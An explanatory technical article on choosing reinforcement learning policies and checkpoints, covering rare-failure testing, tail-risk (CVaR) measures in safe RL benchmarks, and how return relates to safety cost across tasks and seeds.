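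Selecting by mean return and selecting by minimum return can give different results when a failure does serious harm in reality but lowers the score only mildly. For example, the walker that falls in 1 episode in 100 returns 600 when it falls and 3,000 otherwise, while a steady walker always returns 2,850. In a test of 20 episodes, the first walker has an 82% chance of not falling, in which case both rules choose it. If it falls once, its mean is 2,880, so the mean rule still chooses it but the minimum rule rejects it. Overall, the minimum rule rejects the falling walker in 18% of tests and the mean rule in about 2%.

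Selecting by the mean is correct if the goal is the highest expected return, because the walker that falls has the higher average, 2,976. An engineer who wants to avoid broken legs would prefer the other walker, but selecting by the minimum would choose it in fewer than one test in five.

The minimum has a different weakness in longer tests. Over 10,000 episodes, the risky policy's lowest return will almost certainly be −5,000 whether it fails once in 200 episodes or once in 2,000. The two policies would look equally bad by the minimum, although one fails ten times as often. CVaR avoids this problem because it depends on how many of the worst episodes are catastrophes.

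### A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes

Running 20 or even 500 evaluation episodes would not have revealed the failures that Uesato and colleagues measured. They trained agents for two tasks. In one, a car drove around randomly generated tracks in the TORCS racing simulator, and hitting a wall counted as a catastrophe. In the other, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing after starting from a random pose, and it failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres.

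The researchers deliberately made failures rare. Training on tracks with sharper turns cut the driving agent's failure rate about 20-fold, and learning partly from recorded demonstrations cut the humanoid's about fourfold. For the humanoid, they also tested the most reliable checkpoint from each run, so an ordinary checkpoint would probably fall more often.

They tested five agents on each task in two ways. Random testing draws starting conditions (a track shape or a pose) from the normal distribution until the agent fails. Guided testing chooses the starting conditions with a neural network trained to predict failures. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, with the lowest and highest values among the five agents in brackets.

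| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

Training the humanoid took about 300,000 episodes. At one fall in 110,000, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding even one, which is more than the training took. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. Guided testing took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network it uses.

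An engineer who chooses policies by mean evaluation return would almost certainly miss a fall this rare. The humanoid gets a large negative reward for falling, but a 100-episode evaluation has less than a 0.1% chance of including a fall. Without one, the reported score would reflect only how high the robot holds its head.

### How the failure predictor works

Training produces plenty of failures, because the agent is worse early on. Uesato and colleagues use those failures to predict where the finished agent will fail:

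1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the algorithm was adding to the agent's actions (where it added any), and whether the agent failed.
2. Discard the earliest episodes, when failures were very frequent. They kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.
3. Train a neural network on the remaining episodes to predict the probability of failure from the other recorded information.
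4. Draw a large batch of random starting conditions, 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, and use the network to estimate how likely the agent is to fail from each.
5. Run the agent once from the starting condition with the highest predicted probability. If it doesn't fail, draw a new batch and repeat.

The fourth step takes little compute because it needs no simulation. Running the agent is the slow part of testing, and the network limits those runs to starting conditions that look dangerous.

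Finding one failure doesn't tell the engineer how often failures happen, because the test concentrates on difficult starts. To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues accept a random starting condition X with probability √f(X), where f(X) is the predicted probability of failure, and run the agent from the accepted ones. They then correct for the uneven sampling:

$$\hat P = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(X_t)}}.$$

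T is the number of test episodes, C_t is 1 if the agent failed in episode t and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f over ordinary starting conditions. The paper shows that the square root gives the most precise estimate when f is exactly right, and it allows other exponents when f isn't.

Suppose 1% of poses are hard, with a predicted failure probability of 0.25, and the other 99% are easy, with a probability of 0.0001. The procedure accepts half of the hard poses and 1% of the easy ones, so hard poses make up about 34% of the test instead of 1%. To compensate, each fall from a hard pose counts as 0.03 falls, and each fall from an easy pose counts as 1.49.

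The estimate equals the true failure rate on average, even if the network's predictions are poor, as long as the network never gives a probability of zero to a pose from which the agent can fall. Poor predictions do make any single estimate less reliable. If the network predicts that a dangerous pose is easy, the test rarely includes it, and most short tests will underestimate the failure rate.

To check the method, the researchers measured the true failure rates with five million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. The guided estimate needed 750 driving episodes to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, guided testing needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. Even 15,000 episodes is far more than a typical evaluation uses.

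### Picking the most reliable of 50 agents

Uesato and colleagues then used both kinds of testing to select a policy from 50 checkpoints of the humanoid agent, evenly spaced through training after the unreliable early period. With each method, they estimated every checkpoint's failure rate and chose the checkpoint with the lowest, picking at random if several were tied.

Under random testing, 36 of the 50 checkpoints had never fallen by the end of the evaluation, so the choice among them was arbitrary. Random testing had still not identified the best policies after 500,000 episodes in total, more than training had used. Guided testing soon found falls among the weaker checkpoints and selected a policy that fell less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing.

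The researchers judged the choices by running each checkpoint for another 160,000 random episodes, eight million in total, which took 231 days of processor time. Two checkpoints still had no falls. The researchers counted each as failing once in 160,000 episodes, so the advantage of guided testing may be larger than they report.

This measurement also showed that reliability fluctuated during training and that the final checkpoint was not reliable. Uesato and colleagues suggest this is because an algorithm that learns from ordinary episodes encounters very few falls by the end of training, so it has little information about how to prevent the remaining ones.

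Random testing in this experiment already ranked checkpoints by failure rate, which is the quantity that matters to someone worried about falls, but it estimated that rate poorly. Ranking by mean return would not have fixed this. An engineer using mean return on the same random episodes would also have had 36 checkpoints without a recorded fall. Ordinary episodes give slightly different scores, so the engineer would probably have seen no ties and would have picked a clear winner based on head height.

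Choosing a policy by failure rate alone makes sense when the task is to stay standing. For the parcel robot, this rule would favour a policy that never leaves its starting position, so an engineer would have to combine the failure rate with the return or set a limit on one of them.

### Whether weaker agents fail in related ways

The predictor learns from agents that are worse than the one it will test, so it works only if those agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the probability of failure is a product,

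$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where x is the starting condition and θ describes the agent. A crouched pose might be ten times as dangerous as an upright one for every checkpoint, while a late checkpoint falls a thousand times less often than an early one from either pose. The early checkpoints then provide a thousand times as many falls from which to learn which poses are dangerous. The network may badly misjudge h, the late checkpoint's overall level of risk, but this doesn't affect which poses it selects.

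The researchers acknowledge that real agents won't follow this formula exactly, and that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They suggest running random tests alongside guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

Their own results support the assumption on both tasks. If the predictor had overlooked a whole class of falls, the occasional fall from a supposedly easy pose would have made the estimates erratic. A simpler test, rerunning the finished humanoid agents from the exact poses that had caused falls during training, was less consistent. For the median agent it found a fall in about 10,000 episodes, far sooner than random testing, but one of the five agents could now handle all of those poses and still fell from others. The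 network can learn the general pattern of dangerous poses, which carried over to the finished agents but isn't captured by a list of past failures.

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) also trains a classifier on failures from training, then searches for the environment settings with the highest predicted chance of failure. It gives two reasons why the predictions only approximate the finished agent's failures. The training data may not be large or varied enough, and the agent takes random actions to explore during training, so a recorded failure may result from one unlucky action. The developers of BlinkMimic, the humanoid system that copies recorded movements, had the same problem with exploration noise. Uesato and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the network the amount of noise as an input.

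*DreamTest* (2026) identifies two ways in which evaluations of such predictors can mislead. Labels recorded during training may be out of date, because the finished agent no longer fails from the same configuration. And a search that starts from known failures may just find them again. The researchers therefore reran the configurations with the finished agent and counted only new failures. By this stricter test, their own predictor, which uses a learned world model to predict how an episode will unfold, still found more new failures on average across three benchmarks than the predictors it was compared with. That is encouraging for the general approach, though a comparison between predictors doesn't measure how closely early and late failures resemble each other.

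The selection experiment also tested the assumption only among checkpoints of the same agent. Policies from different seeds can behave very differently. Some humanoids learned to hop on one leg and others to walk backwards, and a pose that is dangerous for one gait may be harmless for another. An engineer choosing between seeds would probably need to train a predictor on each run's own log. If a policy comes without its training log, there may be no weaker agents to learn from, and the engineer would have to create some or use random testing instead.

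## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks show

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning count safety violations separately from reward, so their results show how dangerous each policy was as well as how well it performed. On some tasks the policies with the highest returns had the most violations, but on others they had the fewest, so a high average return was not a reliable sign of danger.

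### How the benchmarks score a policy

Safety Gym set the pattern in 2019 by averaging each agent's return and cost over many episodes and comparing the average cost with a budget. Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues released in 2023, scores agents the same way, and *CRAX* calls it the most widely used benchmark for safe control of simulated robots. In its navigation tasks, a robot crosses a floor scattered with hazards to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, and each step adds 1 to the cost for every type of violation occurring at that step. In its locomotion tasks, each step a simulated robot runs above a speed limit adds 1. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the usual budget is 25.

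The formal problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected cost per episode and d is the budget. Many algorithms approach it by maximising J_R − λ(J_C − d), where λ is a fine that rises while the estimated mean cost is above d. The size of the fine depends only on the mean. A robot that speeds for 25 steps in every episode and one that speeds for 250 steps in every tenth episode have the same mean cost, so both meet the budget and both get the same fine.

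That second robot is as bad as a policy within the budget can be, measured by the worst tenth of its episodes. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth can contribute at most the whole of the mean:

$$J_C \ge 0.1 \times \text{CVaR}_{0.1},$$

where CVaR₀.₁ is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. A mean of 25 therefore allows a worst-tenth cost of up to 250.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs during training has an expected cost within the budget, but the theorem limits only the expected cost.

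Papers usually rank methods by discarding those whose average cost exceeds the budget and comparing the average returns of the rest. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Safety-Gymnasium results table highlights the method with the highest IQM return among those with a mean cost of at most 25. *CRAX* gives a "win" to the method with the highest reward among those with a mean cost below 25. An engineer could apply the same rule to a pool of policies.

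In *CRAX*, P3O won the most combinations of task and difficulty, 8 of 24, but stayed within the cost budget on only 71% of the 24. P3O raises its cost penalty whenever the policy breaks the constraint. PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty, stayed within the budget on 96% but won only two. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, also won two, because its mean cost happened to stay under the budget of 25 on those tasks.

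### Passing a ten-episode check

Suppose an engineer applies this rule with short tests. The engineer runs each policy for ten episodes, rejects any with a mean cost above 25, and deploys the remaining policy with the highest mean return. One candidate has a cost of 100 in 30% of episodes and no cost in the rest. Its expected cost is 30, which exceeds the budget of 25.

It passes the check if no more than two of the ten episodes are costly, because two costly episodes give a mean of 20 and three give 30. The probability of this is

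$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.028 + 0.121 + 0.233 \approx 0.38.$$

If the pool contains five such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.62⁵, or 91%. Those that pass also look safer than they are, because their measured mean cost averages about 15, half the true figure.

| Test episodes per policy | One such policy passes | At least one of five passes |
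|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 91% |
| 100 | 16% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | about 0.1% |

Whether the engineer then deploys one of the five depends on their returns. Suppose the pool also includes a policy that never incurs a cost and has a return of 20. If the five risky policies return 25, because they take short cuts through the hazards, the engineer picks one of them 91% of the time. If they return 15, the engineer never picks one. The budget check has little effect in either case, so the risk of deploying one depends mainly on whether return and cost rise together in real pools.

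A stricter check would apply the budget to the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. In a ten-episode test, that is the single worst episode, and the policy in the example would pass only 3% of the time. But this check can still miss rarer violations. A policy with a cost of 100 in 3% of episodes has an average cost of 3 overall and 30 over the worst tenth, which is over budget. It would still pass a ten-episode test 74% of the time and a 100-episode test 42% of the time.

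### Which checkpoint a paper reports

*CRAX* reports results for the final policy of each run, averaged over 128 episodes. This avoids the winner's curse, because the policy was not chosen for its score, but an engineer might not deploy that policy. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that a checkpoint chosen by validation usually outperforms the last one.

The choice of checkpoint can also affect safety. On a *CRAX* task where a humanoid walks forward under a speed limit, three of four constrained methods exceeded the cost budget during training, though all four finished within it. P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself. A library that kept the checkpoint with the highest mean return, without looking at cost, could save one from when the policy was over budget.

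Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own method and seven others with ten seeds each. They used periodic ten-episode evaluations to select one checkpoint per seed, then ran each selected checkpoint for 1,000 new episodes. Clary and colleagues recommend separating selection from testing in this way. A policy with no violations in 1,000 episodes probably has a failure rate below 0.3%, whereas ten episodes without violations only rule out rates above about 26%.

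They don't say whether the ten episodes ranked the checkpoints by reward, by safety or by both, but their results still show how unsafe a selected checkpoint can be. In both of their simulated tasks, following the reference path exactly would break a safety limit. In one, a vehicle has to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a curve that swings 2.5 metres to each side. In the other, a quadrotor has to stay below a 3-metre ceiling while following a loop that peaks half a metre above it. The table gives the typical tracking error (the interquartile mean across seeds), the share of safe episodes out of 10,000, and that share for the worst of the ten seeds.

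| Method | Lane: sideways error | Safe episodes | Worst seed | Quadrotor: position error | Safe episodes | Worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty of 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 0% | 1.00 m | 47.3% | 0% |
| SAC, penalty of 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% | 0% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 0% | 10.62 m | 70.0% | 0% |
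| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 96.8% | 1.99 m | 100% | 100% |
| PS2 (their method) | 0.53 m | 100% | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% | 100% |

SAC-Lagrangian and CPO (constrained policy optimisation, which limits each update to changes that should keep the expected cost within the budget) both had a budget of zero here. A policy whose costs average zero never incurs a cost, so a safe average could not have hidden a bad tail. Both algorithms failed because they didn't meet the constraint on average cost.

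At least one seed of each was unsafe in all 1,000 test episodes. Ten episodes would have been enough to show that such a policy was unsafe. Either the selection method did not account for safety, or the run produced no safe checkpoint.

Short tests are more likely to miss failures in methods that rarely fail. The worst quadrotor policy trained with a penalty of 1,000 exceeded the ceiling in about two of its 1,000 episodes, and a ten-episode test would miss this 98% of the time. Model predictive shielding, which overrides the policy whenever a backup controller could not recover from the policy's next action, failed in 2.2% of lane episodes. At that failure rate, a ten-episode test would show no failures 80% of the time.

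On the lane task, the two least safe methods steered more accurately than every other method except PS2, which matched their accuracy without leaving the lane. PS2 alters any action that would leave a backup controller unable to return the vehicle to a small region that the researchers have proved safe. This guarantee depends on knowing the vehicle's dynamics exactly. On the quadrotor task, PS2 was the safest and most accurate method, while CPO was by far the least accurate and still violated the ceiling constraint in 30% of episodes.

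### Five standard algorithms and their worst episodes

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They ran the final policy from each training run for 100 episodes, with a new layout each time, and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is within the cost budget of 25.

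Three of the algorithms, SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, add an adjustable penalty to a standard method. CPO and FOCOPS instead constrain each update of the policy. In the table, PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 are easier and harder versions of a task in which a simple robot must reach goals. In PointButton1, the robot must press buttons.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost | Multiple of budget |
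|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
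| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of these was tail-safe. The worst-tenth cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, though the highest figure comes from a single run.

CPO was the only one of the five PointGoal1 algorithms with a mean cost within the budget, so the benchmarks' usual rule would select it, even though it had about a ninth of TRPO-Lagrangian's return and a somewhat larger tail. The worst 10% of CPO's episodes had an average cost of 139, which accounts for about 14 of its mean of 19, so the other 90% averaged about 6.

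On each of the three tasks, the algorithm with the highest return also had the lowest tail cost. If high returns came from taking risks, we would expect the opposite. With only three runs each, the top three algorithms on PointGoal1 are too close together for their order to mean much. The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is clearer, since it had less than half their return and about twice their tail cost.

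A likely explanation is that a robot that has learned to reach goals quickly spends little time in any one place, while a less skilled robot may get stuck inside a hazard and add to its cost at every step. A worst-tenth cost of 455 means that violations occurred during a large part of those episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tracked cost within individual episodes of a later method and found that cost built up over long stretches of the costliest navigation episodes, though they did not test whether the robots were stuck.

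This complicates the claim that a high return signals danger, but it doesn't refute it. The table compares algorithms of very different ability, whereas an engineer at the end of a project usually compares policies that have all learned the task. Those policies differ less in skill, so a higher return may be more likely to come from shortcuts.

### Raising the price of violations

If these policies were unsafe only because the constraint was too weak, a stronger one should have fixed them. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

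- Train a network to predict whether the robot can avoid violations from its current position, and pursue reward only where it can.
- Tell the policy how much of its budget is left, and replace the reward with a penalty once it has spent the budget.
- Set the fine according to the ten most recent training episodes, using their worst tenth or a similar measure of the tail instead of their mean.
- Predict a whole range of possible future costs for each action, and penalise the upper part of that range.

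The experiments covered 38 configurations with one seed each. As each method penalised cost more heavily, the return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 PointGoal1 policies measured in the standard way came within the budget. On PointButton1, the return stayed near zero at every setting for both approaches tested, and the worst-tenth cost ranged from 200 to 420.

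Accepting a lower return therefore did not improve safety on these tasks. An engineer who chose the lower-scoring of two policies, assuming the higher-scoring one must be taking risks, could easily end up with a policy that was both worse at the task and more dangerous. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, which makes it hard to penalise dangerous positions without also penalising progress, but they say their experiments don't isolate the cause.

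### Running under a speed limit

Tetteh and Fleming got different results on four locomotion tasks, where they compared SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with OQ-SAC. OQ-SAC, which they adapted from an earlier method, penalises the predicted upper tail of the cost and explores more boldly in training than in testing. The table gives the average return, with the worst-tenth cost in brackets.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
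|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 (0) | 3,255 (597) | 3,146 (581) |
| Hopper | 877 (1.0) | 1,164 (97) | 517 (18) |
| Ant | 2,656 (0.9) | 2,909 (6.1) | 171 (15) |
| Walker2d | 1,617 (10.7) | 1,273 (6.8) | 551 (54) |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian had the highest return and also the largest tail, though PPO-Lagrangian's was nearly as large on HalfCheetah. This is because the reward function rewards speed and the cost function penalizes it. An engineer who ranked the algorithms by return alone would pick SAC-Lagrangian on both tasks, although it was far over the budget.

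Checking mean cost against the budget of 25 would prevent this mistake. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost was 308 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, so it would be rejected on both. Among the algorithms with a mean cost within budget, OQ-SAC has the highest return on three tasks and SAC-Lagrangian has the highest on Ant. In each case, the average worst-tenth cost is also within 25, although one of OQ-SAC's five Walker2d seeds was slightly over, at 28.3.

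The tail was not hard to control on these tasks. On Hopper, a simpler version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean cost instead of the tail had a higher return (1,246) and a worst-tenth cost of only 0.5. In a single-seed comparison, SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper when trained with a budget of 10 or 5 and tested against 25. Training with a tighter budget is a simple precaution, but it can reduce reward. When *CRAX* trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, tightening the budget by 10 lost much more reward than loosening it by 10 gained.

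Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes both safe and high-scoring. Over 200 episodes, one OQ-SAC policy stayed within the budget in every HalfCheetah episode, and another did so in 99.5% of Walker2d episodes. Both had typical returns above 2,900. On PointButton1, only about 7% of episodes were safe, and on PointGoal2 the safe episodes earned almost no return.

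In PointPush1, a navigation task in which the robot pushes a box, OQ-SAC's mean cost was 20, within the budget, but its cost averaged 204 over the worst tenth of episodes. The published ratio of the two is 10.2, slightly above the maximum possible ratio of 10, presumably because the mean was rounded. Almost all of the cost therefore came from the worst tenth of episodes. The return was about zero, so this was not a capable policy that occasionally failed.

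Every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task and every task without one was a navigation task, so the experiments can't separate the effect of task type from the effect of how costs arise.

### More hazards, same return

Tetteh and Fleming tried to separate them by varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1 and keeping everything else fixed, including OQ-SAC's settings. They trained one seed for each number of hazards.

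| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With eight hazards instead of one, the return was almost the same, but the worst-tenth cost was more than four times as high. The reward on this task doesn't include the hazards, so a robot that drives through them to the goal scores about as well as one that has none in its way. The return therefore didn't indicate whether a policy was safe.

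The policy trained with two hazards never learned the task. It stayed within the budget in 94 of 100 episodes, more often than any other policy, but its average cost over the worst tenth of episodes was the third highest. The six episodes over budget must have had an average cost between about 177 and 194. A ten-episode test would include no such episode about 54% of the time, and the engineer would then see a robot that fails at the task but appears safe.

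Each setting was trained with one seed, so the two-hazard result may be due to chance. Training that setting again with a different seed might well have produced a policy with a return near 27.

### Three seeds and twenty

*CRAX* trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on eight tasks and calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would have been with fewer seeds. With two seeds, the interval extended about 90% of the mean score above and below the mean. With three, the intervals for different algorithms overlapped for most of training, so it was unclear which algorithm was best.

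On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A few runs are likely to agree whenever training fails only occasionally, so a narrow interval was not always reassuring.

The number of seeds needed also depended on the task. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% of the mean on the simpler navigation tasks but about 30% on the three hardest tasks, where it stayed roughly as wide with 20 seeds. *CRAX* attributes the wide intervals to agents that occasionally fail to learn.

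These intervals average the uncertainty in reward and in cost, and describe an algorithm's mean performance, so an engineer could not use them to identify which of the 20 policies is dangerous. *CRAX* shows that tuning affects reward and cost differently. Across most settings of three constrained algorithms, the mean cost stayed close to the budget, while the reward depended strongly on ordinary training settings. Changing one setting, which limits the size of each policy update, raised the reward on the box-pushing task from around 30 to about 81 for three algorithms. An engineer who tuned these algorithms for reward would probably not push the mean cost far over the budget, but these averages can't show what would happen to the tail.

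### Whether the seed with the highest return is the riskiest

The most direct test would be to train many policies with the same algorithm, rank them by return, and check whether the best one also had the most violations. Hardly anyone has done this, and none of the benchmark studies described here set out to. Readers can't do it themselves from the usual tables of means and standard deviations. Tetteh and Fleming plot the return and worst-tenth cost of each locomotion run, but they don't analyse whether the two rise together.

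Tetteh and Fleming's other study, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), comes closest. They tested whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, could help simulated cars avoid collisions. They published results for individual seeds on two sets of driving tasks, which allow a rough check.

In the first, FormulaOne, a racing car must follow a walled track. The easiest level has no barriers, and no policy incurred any cost there. The table covers the two levels with barriers, and only the algorithms whose reported return excludes the CLIP bonus. Each row compares three seeds by their averages from the end of training.

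| Algorithm | Level | Highest return | Cost of that seed | Costs of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1.71 | 191 | 187, 274 |
| PPO | 2 | 1.52 | 287 | 240, 281 |
| CPO | 1 | 0.38 (two seeds tied) | 24 and 54 | 28 |
| CPO | 2 | 0.72 | 58 | 19, 31 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 | 1.44 | 137 | 24, 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1.01 | 43 | 20, 104 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with a novelty signal | 1 | 1.38 | 87 | 42, 58 |
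| PPO-Lagrangian with a novelty signal | 2 | 0.87 | 30 | 44, 64 |

The seed with the highest return also had the highest cost in four of the seven rows without a tie. If return and cost were unrelated, this would happen in about a third of rows, and there would be about a 17% chance of seeing it in four or more of the seven. The pattern weakly supports the claim, but chance could easily have produced it.

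The budget affected the choice of policy more than the ranking did. For both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, exactly one seed in each row had a cost within 25, so an engineer who applied the budget first would have had only one policy left. On level 1, the engineer would have chosen a PPO-Lagrangian policy with a cost of 24 instead of one with a cost of 137, and the return would have been about a quarter as high.

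A more basic problem with this evidence is that none of the policies tested completed even one of the route's seven stages. Across six groups of runs, average cost rose almost in step with the distance the car travelled (a correlation of 0.98). A higher return meant that the car had moved further and so hit more barriers. The safest car was more or less the one that stayed still, which would not be worth deploying.

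The other set of tasks, MetaDrive, in which a car drives through simulated traffic, showed the opposite pattern. Tetteh and Fleming trained 36 policies at three levels of difficulty, half of them with the CLIP bonus, and tested each for 50 episodes. Average return and average cost had a correlation of −0.995 across the 36 policies, so policies with higher returns almost always had lower costs.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that less movement may explain the lower costs. Judging by the published averages, the reward itself also seems to be part of the reason. Returns are mostly negative, and across the three levels and two training methods, each extra unit of average cost goes with a return four to five points lower. This would be expected if the reward already deducts points for the collisions that the cost counts, in which case ranking by return is almost the same as ranking by cost.

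They also counted catastrophes, defined as episodes with a cost above 100, four times the budget. At each level and for each training method, the seed with the lowest average cost also had the lowest catastrophe rate. Given the correlation, the seed with the highest return was almost certainly that seed or one very close to it. On the hardest level, choosing the lowest-cost seed would have cut the catastrophe rate from an average of 32% to about 14% without the CLIP bonus, and from 19% to about 6% with it. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the same 50 episodes were used to choose the seed and to measure its catastrophe rate.

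Whether policies with higher return cause more or less harm seems to depend on how the designers wrote the reward. When the reward penalizes the harm, as MetaDrive's appears to, the highest-scoring seed is probably among the safest. When it encourages the behaviour that causes the harm, as in running tasks with a speed limit, the highest-scoring policy may be among the most harmful unless a budget rules it out. When it ignores the harm, as on PointGoal1, the amount of harm depends on skill and luck. This interpretation rests on a few experiments with few seeds, none designed to test it.

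The MetaDrive results also show that costs measured during training can be a poor guide to costs in testing. The PPO-Lagrangian policies had average training costs of about 30 to 41, depending on the level, but the final policies averaged 81 to 176 in separate tests, which used fixed traffic and removed the random variation in the car's actions. On the hardest level, the policies trained with the CLIP bonus had a slightly higher training cost than those without it (44 against 41) but a much lower test cost (105 against 150). A library that selects checkpoints from recent training episodes would use the misleading training costs.

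Only one of the 36 policies had an average test cost within the budget of 25. Its average was 17, but 3 of its 50 episodes were catastrophes. At that rate, ten evaluation episodes would include no catastrophe about 54% of the time.

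## Choosing checkpoints for language models and robots

Unlike the safe reinforcement learning benchmarks, published work on language models and robots usually ranks checkpoints by a single number, either a success rate or a proxy for it that is easier to measure.

A language model is also a policy, because it observes text, such as a question or a computer's output, and assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. In one common form of reinforcement learning for these models, the model attempts a task several times, a program checks each result, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the mean evaluation return is the share of attempts that pass.

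### Keeping the checkpoint that solves the most tasks

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, trained models to do jobs by typing commands into a computer terminal. They started from GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, and added a rule, DepGPO, for dividing credit among the commands. For every method they compared, they periodically tested checkpoints on tasks held out from training and kept the one with the highest success rate.

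This rule helps methods whose training goes wrong late. In one experiment, the reward under plain GRPO rose and then fell, and the rule let the researchers judge GRPO by an earlier, better checkpoint.

The validation pools were small, with 54 to 65 tasks each. If a checkpoint solves about half of 54 tasks and gets one attempt at each, chance alone gives its measured success rate a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Among ten equally good checkpoints, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse. The published scores avoid this bias because they come from a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench, that played no part in the choice, but the chosen checkpoint could still be worse than one that was rejected.

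The pools also left out some kinds of failure. In one setting, the starting model tried each of 1,376 tasks four times. The researchers dropped the 639 tasks it never solved and the 200 it always solved, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical results. They used 483 of the rest for training and 54 for validation. A checkpoint that could no longer solve some of the 200 easy tasks would therefore not score lower in validation. This might help explain why the GRPO checkpoint chosen in this setting solved only 11.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, down from 15.3% before reinforcement learning.

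### Cheaper stand-ins for validation

Validation takes a lot of computation, since the model has to answer a whole set of questions at every checkpoint. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, reuse the answers that the model gives during training:

1. Collect the questions from the 100 training steps before the checkpoint. With eight questions per step, there are 800.
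2. Measure how unsure the model was about each question, using the probabilities it gave to the words of its own eight answers.
3. Keep the few percent of questions with the greatest uncertainty. At 3%, this leaves 24 questions.
4. Average the rewards on those questions, and choose the checkpoint with the highest average.

They tried this on three small models with three seeds each. They trained the models on school maths problems and tested the chosen checkpoints on four sets of harder problems, which gives 12 comparisons. Their method scored higher than validation in eight, lower in three and the same in one. Most of the differences are small compared with the spread between seeds. On one set of competition problems, for example, a model chosen by their method solved 7.5% ± 6.1, and the last checkpoint solved 6.7% ± 2.9.

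Using validation to choose a language model checkpoint did no better than keeping the last one, scoring higher in six comparisons and lower in the other six. Validation was clearly better in the simulated robot tasks that Echevarrieta and colleagues studied. One possible reason for the difference is that the language models' validation questions resembled the school problems used in training, while the final tests were much harder.

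CVaR selects the worst outcomes. Averaging over the hardest few percent of questions instead selects the questions on which the model was least sure, so it does not measure risk. If a model confidently does something harmful, that episode will probably not be in the sample.

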